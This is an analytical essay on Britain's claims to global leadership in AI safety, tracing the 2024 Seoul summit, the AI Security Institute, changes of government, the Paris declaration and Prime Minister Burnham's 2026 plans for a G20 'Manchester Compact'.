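Donelan made the boldest version of the claim on 20 May, when she announced the San Francisco office. In her full statement, carried in City AM's *UK’s AI Safety Institute set to open in San Francisco*, she said the office "represents British leadership in AI in action" and that other countries could draw on British expertise "as we continue to lead the world on AI safety". She also called AISI the world's leading government AI research team. Newsio's *Britain expands AI Safety Institute to San Francisco* (2024) reported that governments around the world were competing for leadership in AI when she announced the plan.

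An unnamed Whitehall source used the same language that day, saying that Britain "continues to show global leadership" (Hughes, 2024, *Managing AI risks is ‘profound responsibility’, Sunak will tell world leaders*). The source described safety as a joint, international venture, but "one that the UK kicked off with Bletchley". The source also mentioned £2 billion of recent investment from two AI companies, so the claim was partly a pitch to investors. The amounts Hughes reports total about £1.84 billion: £837 million raised by the self-driving car company Wayve and £1 billion that CoreWeave, a cloud computing firm, was investing in Britain.

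Sunak was more modest when he wrote with President Yoon. Their joint article, "Only global AI standards can stop a race to the bottom", appeared on 20 May in Britain's i newspaper and South Korea's JoongAng Ilbo. The Japan Times (2024) quotes their admission that "significant gaps still remain" in the governance of AI. They proposed three principles, which The Asia Business Daily's *Joint Op-Ed Ahead of AI Seoul Summit* summarises:

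- **Innovation:** governments should invest in computing and research, and avoid regulating start-ups excessively.
- **Safety:** governments had agreed at Bletchley to assess AI's risks, and companies should now do more themselves.
- **Inclusiveness:** everyone should benefit from AI, including through its use against poverty and climate change.

The title called for global standards, but the two leaders proposed only to "ask" companies to show how they assess and respond to risk, according to Daum News' *Korea, Britain to co-host global AI safety summit this week*.

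Once the summit opened, British press releases presented its joint outcomes as firsts. In *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, Sunak said that Britain had "led global efforts" on AI and that numerous countries had followed it in founding institutes. Donelan said Britain had "spearheaded the global movement on AI safety". In another release, Sunak called the 16 companies' commitments "a world first", though he also credited South Korea. The commitments were a first only in the narrow sense that Chinese and Emirati companies signed too, since the White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from 15 companies in 2023.

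Ministers claimed leadership on the grounds that Britain had started the summits, had the first AI safety institute, and was testing models before writing laws about them. Sunak had explained the preference for testing first in October 2023, when he said Britain would not rush to regulate a technology it did not yet fully understand.

### Starting the summits

Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, gave Britain considerable credit. In *The AI Seoul Summit*, they wrote that senior policymakers had only recently turned to AI safety, and that after Bletchley it was "firmly entrenched as a top AI policy concern". South Korea and France also agreed to host further meetings, making Bletchley the first in a series.

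But South Korea, the other host, also claimed leadership from the Seoul summit and gave its own account of the summit's origins. In Yoon (2024), *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, the president linked it to speeches he had given at the United Nations, New York University and the Sorbonne, and to a Digital Bill of Rights that his government had announced in 2023. He also mentioned work on AI by the UN and the G7. Daum News reported that one of his senior secretaries, Park Sang-ook, told reporters that "global leadership in digital and AI norms" gained through the summit would help make South Korea one of the world's top three AI countries.

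According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *President Yoon at Seoul AI Summit 2024*, South Korea also succeeded in broadening the discussion from safety to innovation and inclusivity. Donelan had accepted the broader agenda beforehand. At an industry event that the trade association techUK (2024) hosted on 14 May, she described safety, innovation and inclusion as the three ingredients of success with AI. Some companies there wanted to go further and discuss whether countries would recognise one another's standards.

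Allen and Adamson saw some merit in the complaint that the extra topics diluted what had made Bletchley distinctive. French officials had told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics at the next summit. Each host could set its own agenda, so Britain had limited influence over the series after Bletchley.

Seoul was also smaller than Bletchley, but that is weak evidence about Britain's standing. The organisers had planned a "mini summit" with leaders taking part by video, and some guests had their own reasons for staying away. The Asia Business Daily's *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'* reported that an injury kept the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton from flying, and that Mozilla's head of public policy was saving her effort for the Paris summit.

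### Launching the first institute

The UK's claim to leadership was strongest on AI safety institutes. By the time of the Seoul summit, the US, Japan and Singapore had institutes, and Canada and South Korea had announced plans for theirs. Yoon welcomed "the leading role of the United Kingdom and the United States" in founding them. Speakers at the techUK event had discussed AISI as a possible model for other countries and suggested that each institute might specialise.

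The government also had support in the House of Commons, where the Conservative MP Sir John Hayes said on 23 May that it deserved "great credit for taking a lead on this internationally", according to Parallel Parliament. He was praising his own party, but Allen and Adamson reached a similar conclusion. They credited Bletchley with establishing the idea of an AI safety institute and Seoul with turning it into a sizeable cooperative effort. By November 2024, Ilott and Leung counted ten equivalents of AISI in the international network.

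Sunak's statement that numerous countries "followed suit" fits some of them better than others. The US announced its institute at around the same time as Britain. Britain still had a head start in practice, because AISI grew out of an existing taskforce. The Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* dates that taskforce to April 2023 and the American institute to February 2024. The European Union instead created its member of the network, the AI Office, under its AI Act, and the office's main job is regulation.

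The network was also partly an American achievement. The US had its own plan for one, and its institute convened the members in San Francisco that November.

### Testing before legislating

There is a sensible argument for testing models before regulating them. A government that does not know what models can do may regulate the wrong things, and rules about particular techniques can go out of date quickly. Ilott and Leung later wrote that AISI's evaluations gave governments an empirical basis for deciding "if, when and how to intervene". By May 2024 AISI had published its first results and tested one unreleased model, which was more than most governments had done.

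The 16 companies also made a specific commitment to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep severe risks below a threshold, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *AI Seoul Summit Rundown*. But the companies would set those thresholds themselves, after taking advice from "trusted actors" such as their home governments.

TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit: 4 Key Takeaways* quotes Fran Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who told the Guardian it was "problematic" for companies to determine what is dangerous and then choose voluntarily what to do about it. She thought it was good to establish norms, "but now you need some teeth to it". The Guardian's *First companies sign up to AI safety standards* also reported criticism that the standards lacked teeth.

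Events since the Bletchley summit supported Bennett. Eight of the 16 companies had agreed in November 2023 to "deepen" access to their models before release, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Six months later, most of the leading developers had reportedly not done so. A policy of testing models first requires access to them, and a law could have secured that access even if ministers were not ready to regulate anything else.

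EU governments gave the AI Act its final approval on 21 May, the day the Seoul summit opened. In 2024 the Act gave the EU no better access to models for testing than AISI had, because its obligations for makers of general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. Britain, however, had no equivalent on the way. Sunak's ministers had suggested that the most powerful models would eventually need binding rules, but they left office without introducing any.

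### The election

Sunak called a general election on the last day of the summit. Seoul is eight hours ahead of London in summer, so the announcement came after midnight Seoul time. The session times below are from the schedule that The Asia Business Daily published.

| Event | Time in Seoul | Time in London |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' virtual session | 21 May, 8:30 to 10 pm | 21 May, 12:30 to 2 pm |
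| Ministers' session | 22 May, 2:20 to 5:40 pm | 22 May, 6:20 to 9:40 am |
| Sunak calls the election | 23 May, just after 1 am | 22 May, just after 5 pm |
| Junior minister Saqib Bhatti reports to the Commons on the summit | 23 May, 7:12 pm | 23 May, 11:12 am |

The ministers had therefore finished more than seven hours before Sunak spoke. Dods Political Intelligence says the election was called a few hours after Bhatti's statement, but the Commons record shows that Bhatti spoke the morning after the call. He told MPs that "we are only just getting started", although Parliament had one sitting day left before the campaign.

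The election certainly drew attention away from the summit in Britain, and Dods Political Intelligence described the summit as "unwittingly overshadowed". But the modest coverage had other causes. Before the summit, the Korean press predicted that it would attract less interest than Bletchley, and Allen and Adamson attributed the lower coverage to its smaller format.

There is little evidence that ministers planned the week's announcements as campaign material, although the timing could suggest it. The participants at Bletchley had chosen May 2024 for the Seoul meeting six months earlier, and a government that wanted publicity for its AI policy would have been unlikely to call an election on the same day as its last announcement.

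The dissolution of Parliament also ended the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill. This was a private member's bill, not government policy, so its failure did not change the plans of Sunak's ministers.

The law firm Slaughter and May compared the parties' manifestos in *What do the Pope, the Republic of Korea and the Labour manifesto* (2024). The Conservatives wanted to build on Britain's "strong global position" on AI security, keep investing in large computing clusters, and double digital and AI expertise in the civil service. Labour promised binding regulation of the "handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes, and an office to help regulators keep up with new technology. The Liberal Democrats proposed a regulatory framework covering all sectors. They also wanted Britain to join the US-EU Trade and Technology Council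 so that it could take a leading role in global AI regulation.

Labour was proposing an AI law, which Sunak's approach did not include. Many people expected an AI bill in the King's Speech of 17 July, which set out the new government's programme. The speech mentioned requirements for developers of the most powerful models but did not include a bill.

### Labour's cuts

On 2 August 2024 DSIT shelved £1.3 billion of technology plans it had inherited. According to Alliance News' *UK government cuts GBP1.3 billion of UK tech and AI funding* (2024), £800 million was for an exascale supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, which would perform at least a billion billion calculations a second, and £500 million was for expanding the AI Research Resource. DSIT said the Conservatives had never allocated the money. Andrew Griffith, the Conservative shadow technology secretary, replied that research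 spending had reached a record £20 billion a year, that both projects had benefited from the increase, and that Labour had "lower ambitions". Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building for the supercomputer.

Both sides had a point. An unfunded promise is not much of an achievement, but a new government can usually fund what it considers important. Labour did so in June 2025, when it promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh.

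These cuts affected Britain's computing plans more than its work on AI safety. DSIT kept the existing funding for the AI Research Resource, to which AISI had priority access, and did not cut AISI's budget.

Kyle's reported dismissal in July of Nitarshan Rajkumar, an AISI co-founder who was by then a senior policy adviser at DSIT, bore more directly on the leadership claim. Coulter noted that new governments often bring in their own advisers, but some people in the industry thought Kyle had made an avoidable mistake. Around the same time, Labour hired Matt Clifford, the chief organiser of the Bletchley summit, to write its AI strategy. Clifford had also helped shape Sunak's policy, though his new job was mainly about using AI for growth and in public services.

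*The UK's AI Policy Pivot* (2024), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, suggested that Bletchley might turn out to have been "a brief moment in AI safety global leadership". The article treats the end of British support for the San Francisco office as settled, but Coulter had reported only that the government was considering it. The article was right about the change of emphasis, but AISI tested more models under Labour than under the Conservatives.

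### The promised law

In November 2024 the government was planning to put AISI on a statutory footing, which would have made it harder for later ministers to close the institute or change its work. Ilott and Leung expected this would also give developers "long-term clarity" about how to work with AISI.

That month, Kyle said he intended to legislate within a year and make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that no such law had followed by November 2026. Labour continued to rely on voluntary agreements, as the Conservatives had, despite having criticised them for it.

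### The refusal to sign in Paris

France hosted the third summit in Paris in February 2025. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed its closing declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but Britain and the US did not. The British government said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address national security.

That explanation was consistent with Britain's emphasis on severe risks at Bletchley, which the Paris declaration covered much less. But the refusal also put Britain alongside an American administration that disliked the idea of AI safety, and the British fact-checking charity Full Fact warned that it risked undercutting the country's credibility as a leader on safe AI. Even on the government's own account, Britain had failed to get the summit series it started to deal with the risks it cared about most. Three days after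 the refusal, Kyle dropped "Safety" from AISI's name.

### Britain's position in late 2026

AISI has held up better than Britain's influence over the summits. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call it "highly effective" and report that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. They think it could act as an honest broker because neither AI superpower, the US or China, runs it. They also see growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits. The White House's 17-day block on new models in September showed how much AISI still depended on others. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder.

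On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors warned Andy Burnham, the Labour prime minister since July, that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They wrote that it was highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without any human involvement. They also believed, with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also quotes their view that current safety techniques have "significant limitations".

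Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs the next day. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains a transcript of the exchange. Burnham, a Labour prime minister, credited Sunak with establishing AISI and called it "a global asset". He was more cautious than Donelan about Britain's role, saying that Britain had no "monopoly on the wisdom here" but would soon be able to bring other countries together.

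He was referring to the G20, the group of large economies that includes the US and China. Britain holds its presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants the members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists his four aims: humans keep control of AI, developers are open about risks, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public good. AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami that precedes the British presidency.

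The leaders' summit in Manchester is not until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act. In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Barker (2026) thought Burnham's timetable could shift dramatically.

Liam Byrne, a Labour MP on the committee, asked whether the companies would accept these principles. He pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that some people in the leading laboratories had told him intervention was needed. He suggested that independent experts might work inside the laboratories, but he still planned to ask the companies for transparency and offer them AISI's help, and the only bill in his announcement was about cyber security.
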